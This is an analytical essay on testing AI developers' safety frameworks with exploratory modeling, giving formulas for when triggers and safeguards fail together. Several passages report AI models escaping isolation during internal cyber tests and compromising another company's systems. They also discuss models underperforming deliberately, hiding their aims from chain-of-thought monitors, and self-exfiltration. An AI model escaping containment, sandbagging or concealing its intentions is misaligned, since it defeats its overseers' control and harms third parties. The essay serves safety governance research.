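# Stress-testing AI safety frameworks with exploratory modeling and scenario discovery

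## Safety frameworks and the case for testing them against many futures

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which capabilities would make its models dangerous, and which safeguards it will have in place before it builds or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish such policies that September. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025, including those of Amazon, xAI and the South Korean firm Naver.

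These policies began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers have started to rely on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say that California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

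### One rule, step by step

Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer waits. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, uses advice on weapons of mass destruction as an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank.

The capability comes first. Karnofsky's rule covers a model that could coach a malicious person through producing and releasing such a weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. He has in mind somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. This is the danger level, the capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the safeguards are there. (Karnofsky's own word for it is "tripwire.")

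Next the developer needs a test. The most direct test would be to give the model to ordinary people and see whether they succeed, but nobody can run it because a successful trial would release a weapon. Researchers can run a version with a harmless stand-in, but that is expensive and takes months. So most developers, at least when Karnofsky was writing, set tasks strictly easier than the real one, such as questions in chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these tasks is unlikely to manage the real one, but doing well doesn't show that a model can manage it. A developer can therefore set its trigger, the test result that obliges it to act, some way below the danger level, accepting false alarms in order to get advance warning.

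The developer may release the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. To check the first safeguard, the developer can bring in a red team to try to break it, and accept it only if they fail. Security is harder to check because one weakness can undermine the other protections.

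If the developer cannot provide both safeguards, it neither releases the model nor keeps a copy until it can. In practice, this means pausing when warning signs appear, because the model's weights are already stored by the time it has the capability. If the safeguards are not in place by then, the developer has broken its commitment on storage.

### What published frameworks share

Real frameworks vary a good deal around this pattern. METR found nine recurring elements and counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each.

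| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the capabilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security for model weights | To keep unauthorized people from getting the weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | To hold a model back if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
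| Halting development | To stop building it if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not understate the model's ability | 7 |
| Timing of tests | To say when and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Revision | To update the policy over time | 12 |

The dangers these frameworks mention most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR compared the versions current in December 2025, and developers keep revising them. METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, while the comparison used version 2.2.

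These counts show whether a framework contains a clause, but not how much the clause binds the developer. Stelling and colleagues, of the organization SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The grades involve judgment, and Stelling and colleagues grant that low ones may be natural in so young a field. But their complaint about wording is easy to check. Most developers write that they "may consider" some important step, such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate," and leave unclear who makes the final decision. As a result, an outsider often cannot tell what the company would do.

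A grade of this kind is based on the text, so it does not show whether a rule would work in the circumstances where a developer has to use it, even if the developer follows it exactly.

### What a rule without a date still assumes

If-then commitments are attractive mainly because they require no forecast. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same document as people who never expect them. The first group thinks the safeguards will come into force soon, and the second thinks the commitment will require little beyond some testing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) accept the claim about forecasts only in part. They write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction.

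One reason the escape is only partial is that a developer still has to estimate dates to prepare, even if the rule doesn't contain one. Strong security for model weights takes a long time to build. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a developer that expects the dangerous capability in some number of years and hires its security staff accordingly, which is a forecast. Suppose a developer places its trigger two doublings of capability below the danger level and needs nine months to finish its safeguards after a test sets the trigger off. If capability doubles every six months, the developer has a year and finishes three months early. If it doubles every three months, the same framework gives the developer only six months, and the safeguards are three months late.

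The rule also assumes that a developer would keep its promise to pause for those three months. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, which would release a developer if a rival that ignores the rules came close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may be sensible for each company individually, but it makes the pause least dependable when the race is closest.

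The third assumption is that the tests work. A model that looks harmless in testing may prove more capable when somebody prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. A developer can guard against this by having skilled people try to get the best performance out of the model, but, as the table shows, five of the twelve frameworks contain no such commitment. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorized the answers. And a model can reach the trigger between rounds of tests.

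Each of these weaknesses might be tolerable alone. In the example above, tests that understate the model's capabilities by one doubling would cut the developer's warning in half, and the developer would lose more from the resulting pause if it had a close rival. Judging the rule requires looking at a great many such combinations.

### Deep uncertainty

The familiar way to deal with many combinations is to estimate how likely each one is and plan for those with the highest expected harm, an approach policy analysts call predict-then-act. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the danger with Britain's national risk register, where an influenza pandemic was the top risk from 2008 to 2020. The planners foresaw a pandemic but did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and their preparations worked badly against COVID-19.

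Predict-then-act suits problems in which people agree on the odds, as they do about a roll of a die, but under deep uncertainty they do not agree. By the standard definition, which Max Reddel sets out in the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities to feed into that model, or which consequences matter and how much. A planner may be able to list the plausible futures and still have no basis for ranking them by likelihood.

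The arrival of powerful AI fits this description rather well. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared the main ways of forecasting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level systems within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reached very different conclusions about timing and risk.

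These forecasts concern AI in general, and the date at which a model could coach someone through making a weapon is a narrower question. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment do have real predictive value. But even if people can and should always put a number on their beliefs, as a Bayesian would say, a number guides a joint decision only if the others accept it. A safety framework has to satisfy a company's managers, critics and regulators, who already disagree about the odds.

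### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for planning in such situations, and researchers at RAND did much of the work on it. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions and search the results for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan to guard against those conditions and test it again in the same way. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, restates the aim as making better decisions, which does not require better predictions.

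To set up such a test, analysts divide the problem into four parts, which fit a safety framework fairly easily. The uncertain factors are the things the developer does not control: how fast the capability grows, how far tests understate it, how long a safeguard takes to build, and what rivals do. One complete set of values for these factors is a future. The levers are the things the developer does control, such as the height of the trigger, the frequency of testing, and the share of safeguards it builds in advance. A model relates the two, giving each plan an outcome in each future. The measures are the criteria for judging those outcomes. One would be whether a dangerous model ever goes into use without adequate safeguards. At least one more is needed, such as months of delay, because an extremely low trigger would never let a dangerous model through but would stop harmless ones for years.

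Analysts do not have to estimate how likely each future is before they start, and they can add probabilities afterwards if they trust them. Mengesha and colleagues, who use the same principles, note that anyone with a forecast can use it to weight the scenarios.

### Proposals to use the method for AI

Reddel's post, based on a 2022 conference talk in Berlin, recommended this family of methods to policy researchers who worry about global catastrophes. It favors agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors and let the overall result emerge from their interactions. The post is an introduction to the method and uses an epidemic as its example. Others have since called for an open-source model of AI governance that could generate tens of thousands of futures, against which think tanks could test their strategies. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) contains a related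 design for a laboratory that would simulate how companies respond to regulation. The laboratory would look for policies that strengthen or undermine each other, including those that produce "compliance theatre." It would test governments' rules rather than a developer's own.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct criticism of the frameworks along these lines. Mengesha credits them with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to hold models back. He finds them good at "local gating," the control of release decisions inside one company, but weak at adapting when the world outside changes. Each trigger covers one kind of hazard, so a company has no prepared response when, say, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of biological laboratories, or when a model copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve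 itself further. Mengesha recommends RDM instead of plans that depend on contested forecasts, along with a public registry where companies and agencies would file their intended responses. He bases his argument on a reading of the policies and on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety, and runs no simulations. The paper therefore identifies what the frameworks leave out but does not estimate in how many futures the omission would matter.

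Mengesha and colleagues come closest to applying this kind of testing, though they study governments. They considered four classes of threat: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each class, they planned eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, and aimed for variety rather than likelihood. They then asked whether each government capability would apply in a scenario, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much it would help. The same capabilities ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried, mainly the mobilization of institutions and joint international action. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a single gap could undo the whole response.

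The paper rightly presents these results as tentative. Its authors did the rating themselves and covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The exercise also relies on judgment throughout and doesn't simulate time, so it can't show whether a capability would outpace its safeguard, which determines whether an if-then commitment works.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a real developer's framework. Five searches in December 2026, two of research preprints and three of the open web, found none. The searches did not cover the news, and a company could have run such a test privately.

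## Exploratory modeling: what a model can show without predicting

Such a test needs a computer model of how capabilities grow and how developers respond. An obvious objection is that the model can't be checked against experience, because nobody can replay the arrival of a dangerous capability a few hundred times and count how often the framework holds. Military analysts faced the same difficulty decades earlier, and Steven Bankes, a researcher at RAND, worked out an answer.

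### Two uses for a model

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, describes an invented combat simulation. The US Joint Chiefs want it to help them choose which weapons to buy, so the designers include everything that might affect a battle. The program grows to several million lines and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, which take so long to set up that analysts can try only a few cases. Critics find results that look wrong, and the causes are hard to trace. The project collapses, and work on a successor begins at once.

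Bankes attributes such failures to a lack of experiments to check the models against, rather than to size or poor software. Engineers had built very large models with primitive tools, including simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions, and these worked extremely well. Their builders could compare the results with experiments. Nobody can stage a world war several times to check a combat model, and adding detail makes the model look realistic without replacing the missing experiments.

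The journal article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes two ways of using a model. In the familiar way, which it calls consolidative, modelers gather the known facts into one package and use it as a stand-in for the real system. This is justified only if the model has passed experimental tests. In exploratory modeling, each run is a computational experiment that shows "how the world would behave if the various guesses were correct." Analysts make many runs with different guesses to see what follows from each.

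Some parts of a safety framework model could be checked. A developer knows how long its last security upgrade took, and researchers can measure how fast test scores have risen. Bankes grants that such checks narrow the uncertainty, but they do not make the whole model predictive. Modelers would still have to guess how rivals would react to a pause and whether capability will keep growing at a steady rate, and the outcome may depend on both.

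### How an unvalidated run can support a conclusion

One plausible model can provide an "existence proof" against a mistaken belief. This argument can be applied to safety frameworks.

1. Someone claims that the framework keeps dangerous models from going into use without adequate safeguards in every plausible future.
2. In one run of a model, the developer follows the framework and a dangerous model goes into use without them anyway.
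3. The computer has worked out correctly what follows from the assumptions in that run.
4. The assumptions are plausible: nothing that anyone now knows rules them out.
5. Therefore the claim is false.

A single counterexample disproves a claim about all cases, so the run does not have to be likely, and the model does not have to be accurate in general.

Few developers would promise that their framework works in every plausible future, and a single failing run does not refute the claim that it works in most of them. Analysts therefore look beyond a single failure for the conditions that the failing futures share. Readers can then decide whether those conditions are unlikely enough to accept.

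Calculation errors are less of a worry in a small model because people can read the program and check it. Bankes recommends using the simplest model that can answer the question and adding detail only for factors that earlier runs have shown to matter.

Plausibility is harder to settle, because a wrong model can produce meaningless failures. If a modeler assumes that the developer tests its models once a year, when the real framework requires a test every three months, many runs will fail for a reason that exists only in the program. Bankes's answer is that people have to establish the relevance of a result outside the model. They trace a failing run back to its cause and ask whether that could happen. If the cause is that capability doubled faster than engineers could build the safeguards, a reader can judge its plausibility without trusting the program. Bankes expected that the final argument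 would often make no reference to a computer. But if a failure arises from the interaction of thirty factors and nobody can trace it, it may still be the product of a wrong model.

Analysts can also abuse the method by deleting failures as implausible after seeing them, which can rescue any plan. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, advises including doubtful futures at the start and examining the pivotal ones later, because leaving out a future that matters is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. This advice makes later deletions unavoidable, so analysts should justify each one on grounds other than the damage to the plan.

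Runs in which the plan succeeds give weaker support. A thousand successes show that the plan works in those thousand futures, and perhaps in similar ones. If the analyst never tried a doubling time below four months, the runs provide no evidence about a doubling time of three months. If the model contains no rival, no run can show a developer abandoning its pause because of one. *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems* (Lempert, 2002) describes this reasoning as inductive, and like other inductive reasoning it gains strength from serious attempts to prove it wrong. The RAND study therefore recommends having the computer search for futures in which the plan fails. A plan that survives such a search deserves more confidence than one that passed the same number of ordinary runs, though still only within the futures the model can produce.

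### Filling in the four lists

RAND analysts abbreviate the four parts of such a test as XLRM, for exogenous uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R) and measures of success (M). For a safety framework, the lists might begin like this.

| Part | Entries for a safety framework |
|---|---|
| X: what the developer does not control | Doubling time, the months a capability takes to double; measurement gap, how far tests understate real capability, counted in doublings; months needed to build each safeguard; how close the nearest rival is |
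| L: what the developer chooses | Height of the trigger; time between tests; share of safeguards built in advance; whether to pause when a safeguard is late |
| R: how these produce an outcome | Months of warning = (doublings between trigger and danger level − measurement gap) × doubling time; the safeguards are late if building them takes longer than the warning |
| M: how to judge the outcome | Whether a dangerous model goes into use without adequate safeguards, and for how many months; months of delay to harmless models |

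Where an entry belongs can depend on who runs the test, and the choice affects the results. For the developer, pausing is a choice and goes under L (levers). A regulator running the same test cannot be sure the company will keep its promise to pause, and should put the pause under X (uncertainties). The regulator's version will contain more failures, and the difference measures how much the framework depends on that promise.

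The relationships are uncertain too. The formula in the table assumes that capability grows at a steady rate, but it could stall for a year and then jump. Analysts are tempted to vary only numbers such as the doubling time, because that is easier than rewriting part of the model to change the form of growth. The range of futures they try can then be much narrower than it looks.

### Choosing which futures to run

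The most thorough way to sample futures is a full grid, which tries every combination of values. With ten values per factor, a grid takes 100,000 runs for five factors and 10 billion for ten.

Latin hypercube sampling is a common alternative in which the analyst fixes the number of runs first. For 1,000 runs, the analyst divides the range of each factor into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different factors at random. The runs cover each factor's range evenly, however many factors there are, but they cover combinations of factors more thinly. If a framework fails only when each of three factors is in the top tenth of its range, the failures occupy a thousandth of the space, and 1,000 runs have more than one chance in three of missing that region. A directed search, in which the computer uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones,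 may be better at finding such small regions.

Sampling evenly spreads out the runs and does not imply that all futures are equally likely. The framework from the previous section, with a trigger two doublings below the danger level and safeguards that need nine months, fails whenever the doubling time is shorter than four and a half months. If an analyst samples doubling times evenly between two and twelve months, 25 percent of the runs fail. If another analyst expresses the same range as one to six doublings a year and samples that evenly, 67 percent fail, even though the framework and the range of possible futures are identical.

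It is misleading to report the share of failing runs as the probability of failure. People who have probabilities they trust can apply them afterwards. The RAND study recommends also checking how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

### A full cycle: carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, applied the full method to the question of whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize new low-emission technology. Standard economics favors the tax alone unless early buyers benefit everyone else by lowering the price or showing that the technology works, and nobody knew how large those benefits were.

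They simulated a world economy made up of many producers, each choosing among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. Producers differed in their preferences, disliked risk to varying degrees, and learned about a technology by asking others who had used it. The study compared three policies:

- a tax that starts at $100 per ton of carbon, rises by 5 percent a year, and drops back to $100 if the economy shrinks;
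- a subsidy of 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology, which ends once the technology has half the market, or after 15 years if it has not reached a fifth;
- both together.

The measure of success was the value of the world's economic output from 1995 to 2045.

The model had more than 40 inputs, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert set a range for each and accepted only futures that matched the known facts. A future had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no technology could go from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. A search program found 1,611 sets of inputs that passed. Across them, emissions over the following century varied from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons of carbon a year, a range too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

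Robalino and Lempert were able to compare climate policies by varying only five inputs to their model. They first used statistics to find the four inputs that mattered most to the spread of low-emission technology: how far costs fall with use, how quickly producers learn from each other, how much producers differ, and how strongly they dislike risk. Robalino and Lempert then added the damage from climate change as a fifth input and ran the policies on a grid of these five, holding everything else at its average.

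The study scored each policy by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy in the same future. The subsidy alone was never a good choice. The tax alone did best in futures where the four economic factors were all small, as standard economics assumes, and the two together did best in the rest.

They brought in probabilities only at this point, and found that the benefits of early adoption would need about one chance in three of occurring for a government to prefer the combination. They also compared the conditions with evidence, and found that cost reductions a sixth as strong as those estimated for natural gas turbines would justify a subsidy if producers differed and disliked risk. They conceded, however, that their model of how producers learn from each other was almost certainly poor.

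Finally, they tested their conclusion with a second search of roughly 5,000 futures, this time varying all the inputs and looking for cases where the tax alone was the better policy. They found some where producers did not learn from each other, some where producers learned little and all had the same preferences, and some where the cost of energy had no effect on economic growth. The grid could not have revealed this last group because that effect was not among its five factors. In some other futures, the results varied too much by chance to tell which policy was better.

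The conclusion also depended on the relationships in the model. An earlier version based climate damage on each year's emissions instead of the carbon accumulated in the air, and its results were less favorable to the combined policy. The cycle was also complete only in a modest sense, because the combined policy was on the list from the beginning and Robalino and Lempert did not redesign it to deal with the futures in which it did badly.

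Regret would be useful for a safety framework because it distinguishes a poor plan from a future in which no plan does well. If a rival publishes the weights of a dangerous model, every choice of trigger may do equally badly, and then all of them have zero regret. But a plan can have zero regret even when the outcome is catastrophic, so a developer would also need an absolute measure, such as the number of months a dangerous model is in use without adequate safeguards.

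### What other methods find

Sensitivity analysis is the method most similar to exploratory modeling. It normally starts from a best estimate and varies the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. This is an easy way to learn which input deserves better measurement, provided the best estimate is sound. Bankes distrusts the usual practice of trying a handful of changes, because the combined effect of changing several inputs may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

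In the same small framework, for example, a doubling time of six months gives twelve months of warning, and the safeguards need nine. A doubling time of five months gives ten months of warning. If the doubling time stays at six months but the tests understate capability by half a doubling, the warning is nine months, which is just enough. An analyst who changes one input at a time will report that the framework survives each change. If both happen together, the warning is seven and a half months and the safeguards are about six weeks late.

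Scenario planning works with a handful of stories. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five, each with two endings, which policymakers can use to test their plans. The stories are based mainly on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates AI development or several compete. In the fastest one, a leading company keeps its latest model for internal use instead of releasing it, and skips the time-consuming guardrails. A framework that requires safeguards only at release would not cover this case, and a simulation would also miss the problem if its designer had assumed that danger begins with release. Stories are good at bringing up mechanisms that nobody has put into a model, but ten endings are too few to locate the doubling time at which a plan begins to fail.

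In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, proposes testing a policy by writing out a single story. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. The group says this exposes empty slogans, weak analogies, and rivals who ignore their incentives for no reason. In one of its own drafts, the group had the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It then realized that a solid agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so it went back and added an earlier crash program to build it. A simulation would catch that kind of gap only if its designer had already made the pause depend on verification.

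A convincing success story shows that a policy can work, just as a failing run shows that it can fail, but it doesn't show how often the policy would work. The AI Futures Project treats such a story as a minimum requirement and warns against becoming too attached to one path, which is partly why it writes several.

In tabletop exercises, participants play roles in a scenario and make the decisions themselves. Rich Girven of RAND describes one program, Infinite Potential, that had run 52 sessions based on nine crises involving artificial general intelligence, with more than 1,400 hours of play. In one crisis, China announces a $200 billion effort to build such a system within a year, while an American company says it already has one and asks Washington for help. Experienced policymakers struggled with this crisis, and the need for credible technical verification came up repeatedly across six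 sessions.

These exercises provide evidence about human judgment, which a simulation has to assume. Any model of a safety framework needs a rule for when executives give up on a pause, and watching people face that choice is a better basis for the rule than a modeler's guess, even though players in a two-hour game risk nothing. But with about six sessions per crisis, the organizers cannot change one assumption at a time or easily separate its effect from that of the particular players.

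## What it means for triggers and safeguards to fail together

A simulation produces far more futures than anyone can read, so the program has to sort failures from successes using conditions on quantities it tracks. These quantities include a simulated model's true capability, which a real developer can't observe directly, as well as its test results.

For each dangerous capability, the program records when the model reaches the danger level, when a test sets off the trigger, and when adequate safeguards start running. It also records whether anybody is using the model in the meantime.

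A trigger is late if it fires after the model has reached the danger level, and safeguards are late if they start running only after that point. Safeguards can also be inadequate, meaning they are in place on time but don't prevent the harm. Finally, a developer can promise to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready and then go ahead without them.

"Use" has to include use inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

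These definitions leave out an important case, in which nobody anticipated a capability and the framework therefore has no trigger for it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer ask how likely this is. They also ask how likely a developer is to miss a dangerous capability when it arrives, or to have no adequate protection against it. A program can represent a missing trigger as an alarm that never sounds, but only for capabilities its designer has thought of.

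### The warning window

Suppose the trigger sits B doublings of capability below the danger level, and capability doubles every D months. With perfect tests, the developer could see the trigger reached B × D months before the danger arrived. If tests understate capability by G doublings, the model has already gone G doublings past the trigger when a test can first show it, and only B − G doublings remain. The warning window, in months, is therefore

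W = (B − G) × D

Developers test at intervals, say every E months. In the worst case, a round of tests takes place the day before the window opens and misses the trigger narrowly. The next round comes almost E months later, so

the alarm is late if W < E

Building the safeguards takes another S months from the alarm. In the worst case they are ready E + S months after the window opens, so

the safeguards are late if W < E + S

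The example framework, with twelve months of warning and safeguards that take nine months, has no slack if the developer tests every three months.

Worst-case rules suit a framework that promises protection, but they make it look worse than it would usually prove to be. If testing rounds fall at random, the average wait for the next one is E/2, and a window W shorter than E still gives a timely alarm with probability W/E. Rather than assume the worst case, an analyst can draw the test date at random in each future and compare the dates directly. The share of failing futures will then be lower, and the analyst should state which version produced the reported share.

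More frequent testing shortens E but does not lengthen W. If the measurement gap is at least as large as the distance between trigger and danger level, so that G equals or exceeds B, the window is zero or negative and even daily tests would sound the alarm too late. G is the gap when the tests first show the trigger, and it may have grown by then. Collman and colleagues point out that highly capable models may be able to underperform deliberately, and that researchers who caught a model in some worrying behavior have sometimes also found it trying to conceal the behavior. They conclude that the period in which a test can detect a given capability may be short, or may not exist. If a model learned to hide an ability as fast as it acquired it, the tests would never show the trigger, and the program should record that the alarm never sounds.

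The rule also assumes that work on the safeguards starts when the alarm goes off. A developer that starts earlier has a smaller S, and one that keeps the safeguards running from the beginning does not depend on the alarm.

### Which combinations count as joint failure

A late safeguard does no harm by itself if the developer keeps the model out of use until the safeguard is ready, which is why frameworks include a promise to wait. But the developer can keep that promise only if it knows it needs to wait. If the trigger fires late, even a developer that intends to follow its policy exactly will go on using a dangerous model until then.

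A joint failure is therefore a future in which the safeguards are late and either the alarm is also late or the developer goes ahead anyway.

| Alarm | Adequate safeguards | Developer's conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | Uses the model | No failure |
| On time | Late | Waits | Delay, but no joint failure |
| On time | Late | Goes ahead | Joint failure |
| Late | Late | Unaware until the alarm | Joint failure |
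| Late | Already running | Unaware until the alarm | No joint failure |

The length of the failure also matters, and it depends on the same quantities. If the developer goes ahead regardless of the alarm, a dangerous model is in use for E + S − W months in the worst case. If the alarm is late but the developer stops as soon as it sounds, the exposure lasts only E − W months, so pausing shortens it by S months. If the alarm is on time, pausing prevents the exposure altogether, though that exposure would have lasted S months or less. Pausing prevents the most exposure when the safeguards take long to build, but it also costs the developer most in those cases.

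The same definition covers inadequate safeguards if S is the time needed for a safeguard that works. A developer that wrongly believes its safeguard is adequate will release the model, so a joint failure occurs without anyone breaking a promise.

Deciding whether a safeguard is adequate is much harder than comparing dates. The usual evidence is that people tried to defeat it and failed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study the safety of critical systems at the University of York, object to relying on this. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument. If a developer's case rests on finding nothing wrong just before release, it depends on how well the developer looked. OpenAI seems to accept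 some of this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, although the company says it is still working toward a full safety case of the kind used in aviation.

To simulate a safeguard, an analyst has to put a number on its adequacy, such as the share of attacks it stops. Developers publish some of these numbers. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and the newer Astra refused 91.5 percent. Whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on what happens to the other 8.5 percent. OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen for misuse, and if they caught nine out of ten of the requests that the model let through, less than 1 percent of all requests would succeed.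 But that is only a guess, because a request that fools the model may also fool the classifiers.

### Why separate protections fail at the same time

Suppose two protections each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of cases.

Now suppose that one cause, present 5 percent of the time, defeats both protections, and that they fail independently when it is absent. Each protection still fails 10 percent of the time overall, so its failure rate without the shared cause, q, must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, which makes q about 5.3 percent. The two fail together in 0.05 + 0.95q² of cases, also about 5.3 percent, which is more than five times the 1 percent rate for independent protections. Someone who tested each protection separately would find a 10 percent failure rate either way and could not tell the two situations apart.

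Adding more protections helps little if they can all fail from the same cause. A third, equally reliable one would lower the joint failure rate only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, whereas three independent protections would fail together in 0.1 percent of cases. Making the shared cause half as common would help much more, lowering the rate for two protections to about 3.1 percent even if each still failed 10 percent of the time.

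Both conditions in the timing rule contain W and E, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how strongly the failures are linked. A short doubling time or a large measurement gap makes both the alarm and the safeguards late through W. Infrequent testing does the same through E, but slow building delays only the safeguards. Competition could be another shared cause if the race that shortens the doubling time also makes a developer less willing to wait.

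The July incident revealed a link that the formulas leave out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The low estimate therefore made the danger look remote and also left the model unmonitored. When a developer allocates safeguards by estimated capability, any underestimate can cause the trigger and the safeguards to fail together.

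The tests may not have caused the underestimate. Barry writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had led the institute to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. There were also more specific signs inside the company. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warnings weeks earlier or failed to act on them. In a stress test, G should therefore measure the gap between what a model can do and what the developer believes it can do when making decisions, which can be large even when test scores are accurate. Likewise, the date of the alarm should be the date when someone responsible recognizes it.

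The testing itself was a further link, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their cyber abilities fully. Reducing safeguards is a sensible way to shrink the measurement gap, and about half of the frameworks METR compared commit to something like it. But it removes one protection while the developer is probing for the danger. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident, but the models being tested did not have them. In the formula S would be zero, and the program would wrongly report success unless it also checked where each safeguard applied.

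After the incident, OpenAI described its approach as three safeguards that reinforce each other: monitoring, which detects bad behavior; alignment, which makes such behavior less likely; and security measures, which limit what a model can reach. These are different enough that one flaw should not easily defeat them all. A weakness in a network, for instance, has little to do with whether a model would try to exploit it. But a model that had learned to hide its aims could both pass alignment tests and escape the monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that research by Anthropic's scientists and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki said that OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimize the chance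 that models would learn to hide their intentions. Security measures would still limit what such a model could reach, so they are the most valuable of the three in that situation.

Even that independence could weaken. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It argues that protection will then improve along with the models being contained, while defenses run by people might fall behind. But the defending models may share training methods, and therefore blind spots, with the models they guard against. Whether the benefit outweighs this risk depends on how similar the blind spots are, which a stress test could treat as an uncertain factor.

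OpenAI also removed some shared causes of failure. It took out services that several parts of its research environment shared and that an attacker might have exploited. It also redesigned network controls so that breaking into one workload would not be enough to reach the internet.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

Shortly after the incident, OpenAI had to apply its Preparedness Framework to Astra, a model in development that was not involved in the incident. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. Earlier models had reached only the level below, High.

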